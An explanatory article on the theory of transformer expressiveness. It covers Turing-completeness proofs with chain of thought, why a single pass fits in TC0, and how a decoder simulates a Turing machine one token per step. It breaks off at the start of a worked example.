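# Chain-of-thought transformers as universal computers, and why their context grows with running time

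## Transformers, chains of thought and Turing machines

A transformer is a type of neural network, introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current large language models. Given a string of text, it computes the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. A model that must answer immediately runs this computation only once, whereas a model that first writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, runs it again for every token it writes, and each run can read all the tokens before it. Since 2019 theorists have shown that a transformer can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can if it writes enough intermediate tokens, but that without them it can solve only problems that can be solved in a fixed number of parallel stages. In the standard proofs, however, the text grows with the number of steps in the computation, even when the computation needs very little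 memory.

### One pass through the network

GPT, Claude and their competitors are *decoders*, transformers in which each position can use information from earlier positions but not later ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard account of how a decoder computes.

The input is a string of n tokens, w₁ to wₙ, from a finite vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, by adding a vector that depends on the token to another that depends on its position:

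xᵢ = WE(wᵢ) + PE(i)

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with *attention*. Position i produces a query vector qᵢ, and every position j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, in each case by multiplying the position's current vector by a matrix of trained weights. The score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by the square root of their length. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

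αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

Position i then receives the average of the values vⱼ, weighted by αᵢⱼ. The sum in the denominator stops at i because later positions get no weight, which makes the attention *causal*. Several such attention "heads" usually run in parallel. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the position's existing vector.

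After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Commercial systems often pick the next token at random, favouring high scores. Theorists mostly take the top-scoring token, which makes the whole pass a function f from strings to tokens.

Information moves between positions only through attention, and each layer processes all positions in parallel. Only the layers run in sequence, and their number does not depend on the input. A longer input therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps in which to build on earlier results. This is why a single pass stays within a class of shallow circuits called TC0.

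### Append-only decoding

To produce more than one token, the model adds its output to the end of the string and runs again. With a dot for joining strings together, the rule is:

f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

After k rounds the *context*, the sequence the model can read, holds n + k tokens. If the question is 101 × 101, the model may write 10201 straight away, or it may first write the partial products 101 and 10100. If it writes the partial products, they become tokens in the context, and later passes attend to them in the same way as they attend to the question.

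The weights stay fixed, and the only lasting result of each pass is the token it produces. Real systems also store the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them, but the tokens completely determine those vectors. The model therefore has to recover any information about its progress from the string, and this rule never removes tokens from the string.

The model also needs a rule for when to stop. Kolaitis and Sengupta fix the number of intermediate tokens in advance as a function of n. That works for many theorems, but not for simulating arbitrary programs, because no algorithm can compute in general how long a program will run. To simulate arbitrary programs, the model instead stops when it emits a special token.

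### Turing machines

Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation consists of a tape divided into cells, a head positioned over one cell, a finite set of states, and a transition function δ that determines each step. If the machine is in state q, the head reads symbol a, and δ(q, a) = (q′, b, m), then the machine goes to state q′, writes b, and moves the head one cell left or right according to m. The machine halts when it accepts or rejects.

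Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, use a small example in slides for a university course. The machine accepts a string of 1s exactly when its length is a power of two. These are its rules:

| State | Reads 1 | Reads x | Reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | write blank, right, q2 | reject | reject |
| q2 | write x, right, q3 | right, q2 | accept |
| q3 | right, q4 | right, q3 | left, q5 |
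| q4 | write x, right, q3 | right, q4 | reject |
| q5 | left, q5 | left, q5 | right, q2 |

The machine blanks the leftmost 1, which serves as a marker but still counts. Each sweep to the right then crosses out every second 1 that remains, so the count halves. If a sweep meets an odd count greater than one, the machine rejects. If only the marker is left, it accepts. On the input 11 the run looks like this, with cells numbered from 0 and an underscore for a blank:

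| Step | State | Tape | Head on cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | q1 | 1 1 _ | 0 |
| 2 | q2 | _ 1 _ | 1 |
| 3 | q3 | _ x _ | 2 |
| 4 | q5 | _ x _ | 1 |
| 5 | q5 | _ x _ | 0 |
| 6 | q2 | _ x _ | 1 |
| 7 | q2 | _ x _ | 2 |

In the seventh step the machine reads a blank in state q2 and accepts. (The slides' trace ends a row earlier, on the x.) Each row is a *configuration*, which consists of the state, the head position and the contents of the tape. The machine needs only the latest configuration to continue, so someone who lost every earlier row could still finish the run correctly.

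The running time T is the number of steps, here 7, and the space S is the number of cells the machine uses, here 3. T grows faster than S as the input gets longer. When n is a power of two, the machine makes log₂ n sweeps there and back, each taking 2n steps, and the first step and the last pass add n + 1 more. So T = 2n log₂ n + n + 1, while S = n + 1. On 1,024 ones the machine takes 21,505 steps and uses 1,025 cells.

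The gap between T and S can be far wider. A machine with |Q| states and |Γ| tape symbols that uses only S cells has at most |Q| · S · |Γ|^S configurations. If it halts, it never repeats a configuration, because a repeat would make it loop forever. T can therefore be at most exponential in S. A binary counter with S digits comes close to this limit, since it can count through 2^S values. Conversely, a machine can visit at most T + 1 cells in T steps.

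### What "Turing-complete" means

Turing also showed that a single machine can simulate any other Turing machine. This *universal machine* takes as input a description of a machine M and a string w, and does whatever M would do on w. It is the theoretical ancestor of the stored-program computer, whose hardware stays fixed while programs are loaded as data.

A function is computable if some Turing machine computes it. A class of devices is *Turing-complete* if, for every computable function, some device in the class computes it on inputs of every length. The device can depend on the function but not on the input or its length.

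*Transformers with intermediate steps* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes from the same course, states the full claim for transformers. For any Turing machine M, there is a decoder f that matches M on every string w. If M accepts w, f outputs an accepting token after some number of intermediate tokens; if M rejects w, f outputs a rejecting token; if M runs forever, f never outputs either. The decoder uses an idealised form of attention that reads only the highest-scoring positions and averages them if they tie. Since M can be a universal machine, the theorem also implies that a single decoder can run any program in its prompt. People disagree about whether "Turing-complete" is the right word for an actual model, which has a bounded context window.

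The phrase "inputs of every length" is important here. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) points out that if inputs have a maximum length, every problem becomes finite and many of the distinctions between classes vanish. A big enough lookup table would solve any such problem. To the objection that real models always have a maximum, the paper replies that the maximum keeps rising and that some of the theory's predictions already show up on quite short strings.

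### Complexity classes and what separates them

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It defines the smallest classes using Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, with a separate circuit for each input length *n*. A circuit's *depth*, the longest path from an input to the output, measures parallel time. A simple algorithm must be able to generate the circuit for each *n*, so that no one can build precomputed answers into the circuits.

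| Class | Resources allowed | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with majority gates | are more than half of the input bits 1? |
| NC1 | circuits of depth proportional to log n, at most two inputs per gate | is a Boolean formula true for given values of its variables? |
| L | a Turing machine with about log n cells of working space, besides a read-only input | does a path connect two points in an undirected graph? |
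| P | a Turing machine with T polynomial in n | what does a given Boolean circuit output on a given input? |
| PSPACE | a Turing machine with S polynomial in n | is a formula with "for all" and "there exists" over its Boolean variables true? |

Each class contains the one above it. L lies inside P because a machine with about log n cells has only polynomially many configurations, so any such machine that halts does so in polynomial time.

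Showing that a larger class contains anything new is much harder. The space hierarchy theorem of 1965 proves that sufficiently more space always allows new problems to be solved, so L is strictly smaller than PSPACE. Therefore L differs from P or P differs from PSPACE, but nobody has proved which. Researchers conjecture that each class in the table differs from the next one down, but they haven't proved it for any of these pairs. As Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026, even TC0 = P has not been ruled out.

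Their survey came out shortly before AI systems settled a long series of problems in complexity theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of theory results that OpenAI released in October, includes a proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness does not let machines with logarithmic space solve more problems. It also includes a way to simulate one-tape machines that run in time t using roughly t^(2/5) space. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time, and it lies between P and PSPACE.

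None of this proves that neighbouring classes in the table are different. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judged in the Computational Complexity post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the new proof offers no technique for separating the traditional classes. On 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he still did not expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP. But Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) feeling for the first time that such a proof is "not far".

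The open status matters because many proofs that a kind of transformer can't solve a problem assume that two complexity classes differ. Such conjectures can fail. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, requires time exponential in the number of variables, and researchers had derived many hardness results from it. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with a faster algorithm, described in Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was a stronger claim than P ≠ NP because it set an exponential lower bound, while the conjectures about the table require only some gap. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) estimated that the refutation lowered confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, with one point regained after VP ≠ VNP. It still seems reasonable to rely on the conjectured gaps, provided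 they are treated as unproven.

### Expressiveness, learnability and cost

All of these classes concern *expressiveness*, which is what a transformer can compute under some setting of its weights. The proofs usually set the weights by hand. *Learnability* is the question of whether training on examples finds such weights. Strobl and colleagues call expressiveness a prerequisite for trainability, because training can't find weights that solve a problem if none exist. Expressiveness doesn't guarantee learnability, since training may still miss suitable weights.

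In 2022 Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Two years earlier, Bhattamishra and colleagues had tried and failed to train transformers on parity with strings of only 2 to 50 symbols.

A proof that some decoder reaches the right answer may leave open how much computation it needs. A decoder runs one pass per token, and attention in each pass covers the whole context. On 1,024 ones, a decoder that writes one token for each step of the power-of-two machine would append more than 21,000 tokens to its context to imitate a tape of 1,025 cells.

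## 2019 to 2023: the first universality proofs and the limits of a single pass

Universality proofs for neural networks are older than the transformer. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and after each one updates a fixed number of values, its hidden state. In 1992 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network with a fixed set of neurons and weights can simulate any Turing machine, as long as it calculates with exact fractions. Their construction keeps the machine's memory in the digits of those fractions. A stack of bits b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, with b₁ on top, becomes a single number:

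q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/4² + (2b₃ + 1)/4³ + …

The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or 55/64. To read the top bit, the network computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, which here gives 1. To remove that bit, it computes 4q − 3, which gives 7/16, the code for the stack 0, 1. Two such stacks represent a tape, one for the cells to the left of the head and one for the rest.

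In this scheme a tape of S cells needs about S digits, and nothing grows with the running time. But the required precision grows with the tape, and a 32-bit fraction has room for only 16 such digits.

### The proof of Pérez, Marinković and Barceló

Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló announced that transformers are Turing complete in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) and published the full proof in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021). Like Siegelmann and Sontag, they required the network to stay fixed while the input and the computation grow. Networks with unbounded external memory are Turing complete almost automatically, so the interesting question was whether attention alone is enough.

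The proof uses the transformer's original 2017 design. An encoder reads the whole input at once, with every position able to attend to every other, and produces a key and a value for each input token. A decoder then produces output vectors one at a time, each of which can draw on the encoder's keys and values and on all the decoder's earlier outputs. (Most current language models have no separate encoder, and a proof from 2023 does not use one.) One encoder layer and three decoder layers are enough for any Turing machine. Only the width of the vectors depends on the machine. With |Q| states and |Σ| symbols, the width is 2|Q| + 4|Σ| + 11, or 37 numbers for a machine with seven states and three symbols.

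For each step i of the machine, the decoder produces a vector containing the state q(i), the symbol s(i) under the head, and the direction of the previous move. These have only finitely many combinations, so each vector amounts to a token from a finite alphabet, and the sequence of vectors amounts to a chain of thought.

The machine first moves right across its entire input, which copies the input into the decoder's record one symbol per step. The decoder then computes each new vector from the earlier ones. It already has the current state and symbol, so the first layer can apply the transition function. A feed-forward network turns the pair (q, s) into a vector with a single 1 in that pair's position, then multiplies it by a matrix with one row per rule. The product gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.

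The decoder still lacks the symbol that the head will read next, and it has no tape to look it up on. It must determine where the head is and what the machine last wrote there.

The second layer recovers the head's position. If the head starts at cell 0 and m(j) is +1 for a move right and −1 for a move left, the cell it occupies at step i + 1 is the sum of all the moves so far:

c(i+1) = m(0) + m(1) + … + m(i)

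Attention computes averages, so when all its scores are equal it returns the mean of the moves, c(i+1)/(i+1), instead of their sum, the position c(i+1). The positional encoding supplies 1/(i+1) separately, so the next layer can work with the scaled-down position without recovering c(i+1) itself.

The third layer searches the record for the last visit to that cell. Step i sends out a query, and each step j up to i offers a key:

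queryᵢ = ( c(i+1)/(i+1), 1/(i+1), 1/(3(i+1)²) )

keyⱼ = ( 1/(j+1), −c(j)/(j+1), 1/(j+1)² )

Writing εₖ for 1/(k+1), their dot product is

χᵢⱼ = εᵢεⱼ · ( c(i+1) − c(j) + εᵢεⱼ/3 )

The score is −|χᵢⱼ|, so attention selects the step j whose dot product χᵢⱼ is closest to zero. If step j was on a different cell, the two positions differ by at least 1, and |χᵢⱼ| is at least ⅔εᵢ². If it was on the same cell, the difference is zero and only the small last term remains, so |χᵢⱼ| is at most ⅓εᵢ². That term shrinks as j grows, so attention selects the latest of several visits to the same cell.

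Suppose the head has been on cells 0, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and now returns to cell 1. Here i = 4, and the candidates are:

| Earlier step j | Cell c(j) | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2133 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.0652 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.0395 |

Attention selects step 3, the most recent visit to cell 1, and copies the symbol that the machine wrote then.

If the head has never been on the cell, no entry in the record matches. The cell then lies to the right of every cell visited so far, and the dot product closest to zero belongs to the previous step. That can't be a real match, because the head moves at every step and so was on a different cell. This result therefore shows that the cell is new, and the network outputs a blank.

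### What the proof assumes

The positional encoding for position i contains the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i², and the universality proof relies heavily on them. Pérez and colleagues proved that without positional information, their transformer's output depends only on the proportions in which the symbols occur. It can't tell aabb from aaabbb, so it can't determine whether a string has an even number of a's. It can still determine whether there are more a's than b's.

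The proof also needs *hard attention*, an idealised form that reads only the highest-scoring positions. Softmax would give every earlier step some weight and return a mixture of symbols. The score gap between right and wrong cells shrinks in proportion to 1/(i+1)², so softmax would have to become sharper as the run went on. Pérez and colleagues described hard attention as fundamental to their proof and left softmax as an open problem, which later work took up. They also made smaller departures from standard practice, such as scoring by −|x|, where x is the dot product, instead of by x.

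Finally, the numbers are exact rationals of any size. A corollary in the same paper shows that for a machine that runs for T(n) steps, on the order of log T(n) bits per number are enough, along with at most T(n) output vectors. Critics often call the requirement infinite precision, which overstates it. A run of a billion steps needs about 30 bits to number its positions and a small multiple of that for the other quantities. Siegelmann and Sontag's network would need digits in proportion to the length of the tape. The transformer can use short numbers because it stores its memory in its outputs, and it needs a billion of them for this run.

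Still, log T(n) is not a constant, and Pérez and colleagues stated that their transformer is not Turing-complete at fixed precision. With a fixed number of bits, the positional encoding can take only finitely many values, so a long enough input has two positions with the same value. Such a transformer cannot, for example, check whether all the a's in a string come before all the b's. If a string passes this test and has an a at the earlier of those two positions and a b at the later one, swapping the two letters makes it fail, but the encoder receives the same collection of vectors as before. Since its attention takes no account of order, the network gives the same answer to both strings. This argument applies only to an encoder that looks in both directions, because causal attention in a decoder carries some information about order.

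Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal used that fact in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and Its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020) to give a shorter proof of Turing completeness, in which the transformer simulates a recurrent network of Siegelmann and Sontag's kind instead of simulating a Turing machine directly. They then showed that causal masking can replace the positional encoding. They also partly answered Pérez and colleagues' question of whether the connections that add a layer's input to its output are essential, by showing that the one around the decoder's attention to the encoder is. A drawback of the shorter proof is that the decoder feeds back exact fractions that contain the entire recurrent state, whereas in the earlier proof it feeds back one of finitely many symbols, as a language model does.

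Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, objected that a construction may depend on weights so finely tuned that no realistic amount of data could determine them. They therefore required that the approximating networks also be learnable from a limited number of examples. They showed that transformers can meet this requirement for Turing machines that run for at most T steps, with a number of examples polynomial in the number of states, the number of symbols and log T. This result establishes how much data is enough in principle, but not that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the right weights.

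### Hahn's argument about parity

Meanwhile, other researchers found limits on transformers that must answer in a single pass. Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) examined parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s. Parity is hard in that flipping any single bit changes the answer.

Hahn first considered attention in which each head reads exactly one position. Hahn showed that someone who knows the weights can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that they attract most of the attention. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with the length of the string. A long enough string has a remaining bit outside those c. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer is wrong on one of the two strings.

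Softmax attention needs a different argument, since it gives every position some weight. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, each position's weight in a string of length n is at most a constant multiple of 1/n. Flipping one bit then changes the final output by at most a constant multiple of 1/n. The outputs for odd and even strings therefore move closer together as the strings get longer, and the model can't remain confident in its answer. The argument still allows a small difference between the two outputs, so it is compatible with the parity transformer that Chiang and Cholak built in 2022.

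By 2022 researchers had shown that transformers with single-position attention can solve only problems in AC0, the class solved by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates. This is a severe restriction, because AC0 contains neither parity nor majority. But the transformer of Pérez and colleagues, which averages over ties, can determine majority in a single pass. A limit on more realistic attention would therefore need a class larger than AC0.

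### Why one pass fits in a shallow circuit

The larger class is TC0, which adds gates that count how many of their inputs are 1. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved in 2022 that TC0 contains everything a single pass can compute if attention averages over ties and the numbers are floating-point. Their circuits were *non-uniform*, meaning that no algorithm had to generate them. This makes the bound hard to interpret, because such circuits can solve some problems that no algorithm can.

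*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) removed both the restriction on attention and the non-uniformity. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed only that the vector at each position fits in c log n bits, for some constant c, and that the network's basic operations need no more working space than that. A vector of this size can hold a few pointers to other positions but not the whole input, which rules out Siegelmann and Sontag's method of packing a tape into one number.

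The proof works because a function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = nᶜ possible inputs, so a circuit can contain the whole table. The circuit has one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit, and its depth is 3 counting the NOT gates. For n = 1,024 and c = 2, the function has 20 input bits and the table has n² rows, or about a million. This works for any function of so few bits, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model computes its attention scores or what its feed-forward network does.

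One operation is too large for a table. Attention adds up contributions from all n positions, which together have about n log n bits, and a table for those would be exponentially large. Circuits with counting gates can nevertheless add n short numbers in a constant depth, which Merrill and Sabharwal call d⊕. A layer then consists of these stages:

| Stage | Depth |
|---|---|
| Look up the attention score for every pair of positions | 3 |
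| Add up the scores at each position, to normalise them | d⊕ |
| Look up each normalised contribution | 3 |
| Add up the contributions | d⊕ |
| Look up the result of the feed-forward network | 3 |

Each stage processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but leaves its depth per layer at 9 + 2d⊕. Converting the tokens into vectors adds three levels, so a transformer with d layers has a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d. Training does not change this bound, because it applies to every setting of the weights.

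To make the circuits uniform, Merrill and Sabharwal described a machine that prints the circuit for a given n while using only about log n cells of memory. It goes through the tables row by row and computes each entry as it reaches it, so it only has to keep track of the current layer, position and row.

*Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) shows that the bound still holds at precision far beyond practical use, including for hard attention with no rounding. The bound is also less restrictive than it may sound. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can evaluate a TC0 circuit in one pass if the prompt contains a description of the circuit and an input for it.

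### Which problems a single pass cannot solve

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it by a simple translation. If a single pass could solve a complete problem for one of the classes above TC0, that class would equal TC0, so most of the results below assume the conjecture that these classes are larger than TC0.

| Problem | Complete for | A single pass fails if |
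|---|---|---|
| Find the result of n successive rearrangements of five objects | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Determine whether a path connects two points in an undirected graph | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Determine whether a set of simple if-then rules is satisfiable (Horn satisfiability) | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Determine whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable | NP | TC0 ≠ NP |
| Determine whether a plan exists that reaches a goal | PSPACE | no conjecture needed |

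Each conjecture in the table follows from the one above it, so the conjectures lower down are safer to assume. For planning, the space hierarchy theorem already shows that the classes differ.

The problem in the first row concerns *finite automata*, machines that read a string once from left to right and have a fixed number of states and no tape. Parity needs only two states, and TC0 circuits can compute it. Tracking the order of five objects takes 120 states, one for each order. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that simulating such an automaton is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, there are automata that no transformer can simulate in one pass on inputs of every length, even though simulating them step by step requires remembering only the current state.

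Merrill and Sabharwal also include linear equations, Ax = b, among the problems complete for P, but the P-complete version requires the unknowns to be non-negative, which makes it a form of linear programming. Ordinary systems of equations can be solved by much shallower circuits than P-complete problems are thought to need. A single pass still can't solve them if TC0 ≠ L, because graph connectivity reduces to them. If each edge of the graph is treated as a wire with some resistance, the equations for a current that enters at one point and leaves at another have a solution exactly when a path connects the two points.

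These limits concern exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a large transformer may solve short instances of any of these problems. The precision assumption seems fair for real models, if anything generous. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, while real models use numbers of a fixed size, often 16 or 32 bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal attribute the limit to parallelism. Transformers train efficiently on large amounts of text because they process all positions at once, but any equally parallel architecture should have similar limits. They call this the *parallelism tradeoff* and present it as speculation rather than a theorem.

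### How both results can be true

Merrill and Sabharwal contrasted their bound with the Turing completeness of "infinite-precision transformers" and suggested that real transformers "are not Turing-complete in practice". But precision isn't the source of the disagreement. For a machine that runs in polynomial time, say T = nᵏ, the construction of Pérez and colleagues needs on the order of log T = k log n bits, the same order of precision as in the TC0 bound. Hard attention doesn't explain the difference either, since the bound also holds for hard attention.

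The two results differ in the number of passes they allow. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound applies to a model that answers after a single pass over the input, and they note that a decoder that conditions on its own earlier output falls outside their formal setup. Pérez and colleagues allow as many such outputs as the Turing machine has steps. Each pass is still a shallow circuit, but it can't begin until the previous pass has produced its token, so T passes form a circuit whose depth grows in proportion to T. Chiang and colleagues combine the two findings in their lecture slides, writing that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by generating its steps, "but not if the answer is required immediately".

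If TC0 ≠ L, no transformer with logarithmic precision can solve graph connectivity in one pass on graphs of every size. But a Turing machine can solve it in polynomial time, so the network of Pérez and colleagues can too, using three decoder layers and a polynomial number of intermediate outputs.

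## 2023: how a decoder simulates a Turing machine with one token per step

GPT and similar models have no encoder, and they normalise their vectors in every layer, so the construction of Pérez and colleagues does not fit them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, adapted it to a decoder with normalisation. Their Theorem 2 covers any Turing machine that halts within t(n) steps on inputs of length n, where t is at most a polynomial. For each such machine there is a decoder that reads the input, generates t(n) tokens, one for each step of the machine, and then writes the machine's answer, one token per symbol.

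If TIME(t(n)) stands for the problems that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to t(n), and CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer solves with t(n) intermediate tokens, the theorem implies that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The machine may have a read-only input tape, any fixed number of work tapes, and an output tape. Pérez and colleagues simulated machines with one tape. Hennie showed in 1965 that a one-tape machine can need quadratically more steps than a multitape machine, so simulating a multitape machine with one token per step is a stronger result.

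### What each token records

Each token the decoder writes records only what changed in one step of the Turing machine: the new state, the symbol written on each writable tape, and the direction each tape head moved. Merrill and Sabharwal call these records "diffs". They replace whole configurations, which can be as long as the tape. A machine with |Q| states, |Γ| symbols and k work tapes has at most |Q| · |Γ|^(k+1) · 3^(k+2) different diffs, so a finite vocabulary is enough for inputs of every length. For seven states, three symbols and one work tape, this bound is 1,701.

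Because a diff is so small, no single token contains the tape. The latest token contains the current state, but the decoder must use attention, as in the proof of Pérez and colleagues, to find each tape head and what the machine last wrote there. (An attention head reads earlier tokens in the text. It has nothing to do with a tape head, which belongs to the simulated machine.)

### Finding the tape head

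A special marker stands at position 0, before the input. Position i has i tokens before it. An attention head that weights these tokens equally, and takes the value 1 from the marker and 0 from everything else, returns 1/i. The decoder can therefore compute its position from the text, so the theorem holds with or without positional encodings.

As in the earlier proof, another attention head averages the moves of one tape head, with input tokens counted as 0. It returns h/i, where h is the sum of the earlier moves. This sum leaves out the current token's move because Merrill and Sabharwal assume *strict* causal masking, which lets a position read earlier positions but not itself. The network therefore computes both (h + 1)/i and (h − 1)/i and keeps the one that matches the current token's move.

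### The layer-norm hash

The decoder now has the tape head's position as a fraction, but the denominator changes from token to token. If the head is on cell 3 at token 10 and again at token 20, the fractions are 0.3 and 0.15. To find earlier visits to the cell, the decoder has to treat both fractions as cell 3.

Merrill and Sabharwal do this with an operation that language models already contain. *Layer normalisation* subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and rescales the result to a fixed length, here 1. The *layer-norm hash* of two numbers is

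φ(x, y) = layer_norm(x, y, −x, −y)

The four entries add up to zero, so the subtraction changes nothing and the operation only divides the vector by its length, √(2x² + 2y²). Applied to the two fractions that the decoder has computed, this gives

φ(x/i, 1/i) = (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) / ((1/i) · √(2x² + 2)) = (x, 1, −x, −1) / √(2x² + 2)

The factor 1/i cancels, so the hash depends only on x and can be written φₓ. For example, cell 3 has the same hash at position 10 as at position 20.

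Attention compares vectors by their inner product. For two cells q and k it is

φ_q · φ_k = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product is at most 1. It equals 1 only if (qk + 1)² = (q² + 1)(k² + 1). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves 2qk = q² + k², or (q − k)² = 0, so q = k. An attention head with φ_q as its query therefore gives its highest score only to tokens whose key is the hash of cell q.

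The hash of x can also be pictured as the direction from the origin to the point (x, 1) on a plane, ignoring distance. The inner product of two hashes is then the cosine of the angle between their directions. A weakness of this hash is that the directions get closer together as x grows. The inner product of φ₁ and φ₂ is 0.949, while that of φ₉₉ and φ₁₀₀ is about 0.999999995. The hashes of neighbouring cells near cell k have an inner product of about 1 − 1/(2k⁴).

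### Reading the tape

To read a work tape, the decoder sends out the hash of the tape head's present cell as a query. Each earlier token offers as its key the hash of the cell it wrote on, and as its value the symbol it wrote together with that same hash. The cell a token wrote on is the one the tape head occupied before the token's move. (The formulas that Merrill and Sabharwal print use the cell after the move, which would return the symbol of a neighbouring cell. The lecture slides by Chiang and colleagues use the cell before it.)

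The machine may have written on the same cell many times. The tokens from those writes all match perfectly, and hard attention would average their symbols, so the latest one must score highest. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore subtract a small penalty from the score of each token j. The penalty must shrink as j grows, and it must be small enough that a recent token from a neighbouring cell can't outscore an old token from the correct cell.

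They build it from fractions that attention can compute. An attention head that ignores the first three tokens and takes the value 1 from the next one returns 1/(j − 3), and similar heads return 1/(j − 2), 1/(j − 1) and 1/j. These combine into

1/(j − 3) − 3/(j − 2) + 3/(j − 1) − 1/j = 6 / (j(j − 1)(j − 2)(j − 3))

After further scaling, the penalty on token j is about 0.04/j⁴ for large j. A tape head can't be more than j cells from its starting point at token j, so the hash of a wrong cell lowers the score by at least about 0.5/j⁴, more than ten times the penalty. A token that wrote on the right cell therefore always scores higher than one that wrote on a wrong cell, and recency only determines the ranking among tokens that wrote on the same cell.

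If the machine has never written on the current cell, attention still returns a result from visited cells. The decoder compares the returned hash with the query hash and treats the cell as blank if they differ. An average of several hashes can't produce a false match. A new cell always lies to the left or right of all the visited ones, and the first entry of φₓ increases with x, so the average of that entry over visited cells can't equal its value at the new cell.

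The decoder reads the input tape in much the same way. The key of the j-th input token is φ(1, 1/j), which equals φⱼ, and a penalty of 1 keeps the generated tokens out of the search. A position outside the input produces a mismatch, which the decoder again reads as a blank. A machine with a single tape writes over its own input, so its decoder combines the two searches. It looks for the latest write to the cell. If there is none, it takes the original input symbol, or a blank if the cell lies outside the input.

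The latest write to a cell may be any number of tokens back, so the decoder needs its whole record.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) applies the same search to a computer with numbered memory addresses instead of a tape. Each store operation adds an address and a value to the record, and a load retrieves the value from the latest store to the same address, or 0 if there is none. The decoder reaches any address in one search, whereas a tape head must move there cell by cell. The construction lets the model feed vectors as well as tokens back to itself, and it uses Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation to carry out individual instructions.

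### Applying the transition table

The decoder now has the state and the symbol under every tape head, so a feedforward network can look up the next diff in a table, as in the proof of Pérez and colleagues. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of such constructions, gives a general recipe for such lookups, with one hidden unit for each possible input.

The size of the table limits which machines fit into a given network. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, calculated this limit for a related construction that also uses one unit per table entry. A feedforward layer the size of GPT-3's has 49,152 units, just enough for a machine with 49 states, ten symbols and three tapes, which needs 49 · 10³ = 49,000. The network can omit units for combinations of state and symbols that never occur when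 the machine runs.

Once a token contains a halting state, the decoder starts writing the answer. Each further token moves the output tape's head one cell to the right, and the usual search supplies the symbol for the next token.

### A worked example

The following one-tape machine adds 1 to a binary number whose lowest digit comes first. It changes 110, which is 3 in this notation, into 001, which is 4.

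| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry | write 1, left, back | write 0, right, carry | write 1, left, back |
| back | write 0, left, back | does not occur | halt |

In the carry state the machine turns 1s into 0s until it finds a 0 or a blank, which it turns into a 1. In the back state it returns over the cells it has just set to 0 and halts when it passes the left end of the number.

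The text begins with the marker at position 0 and the digits 1, 1 and 0 at positions 1 to 3. The digits are in cells 0 to 2 of the tape. At the last digit the decoder generates a start token, which puts the machine in the carry state without writing or moving. From then on, the decoder computes the following at each position:

| Position i | Token at this position | Tape head on cell | Cell divided by i | Symbol retrieved | Where it comes from | Next token |
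|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
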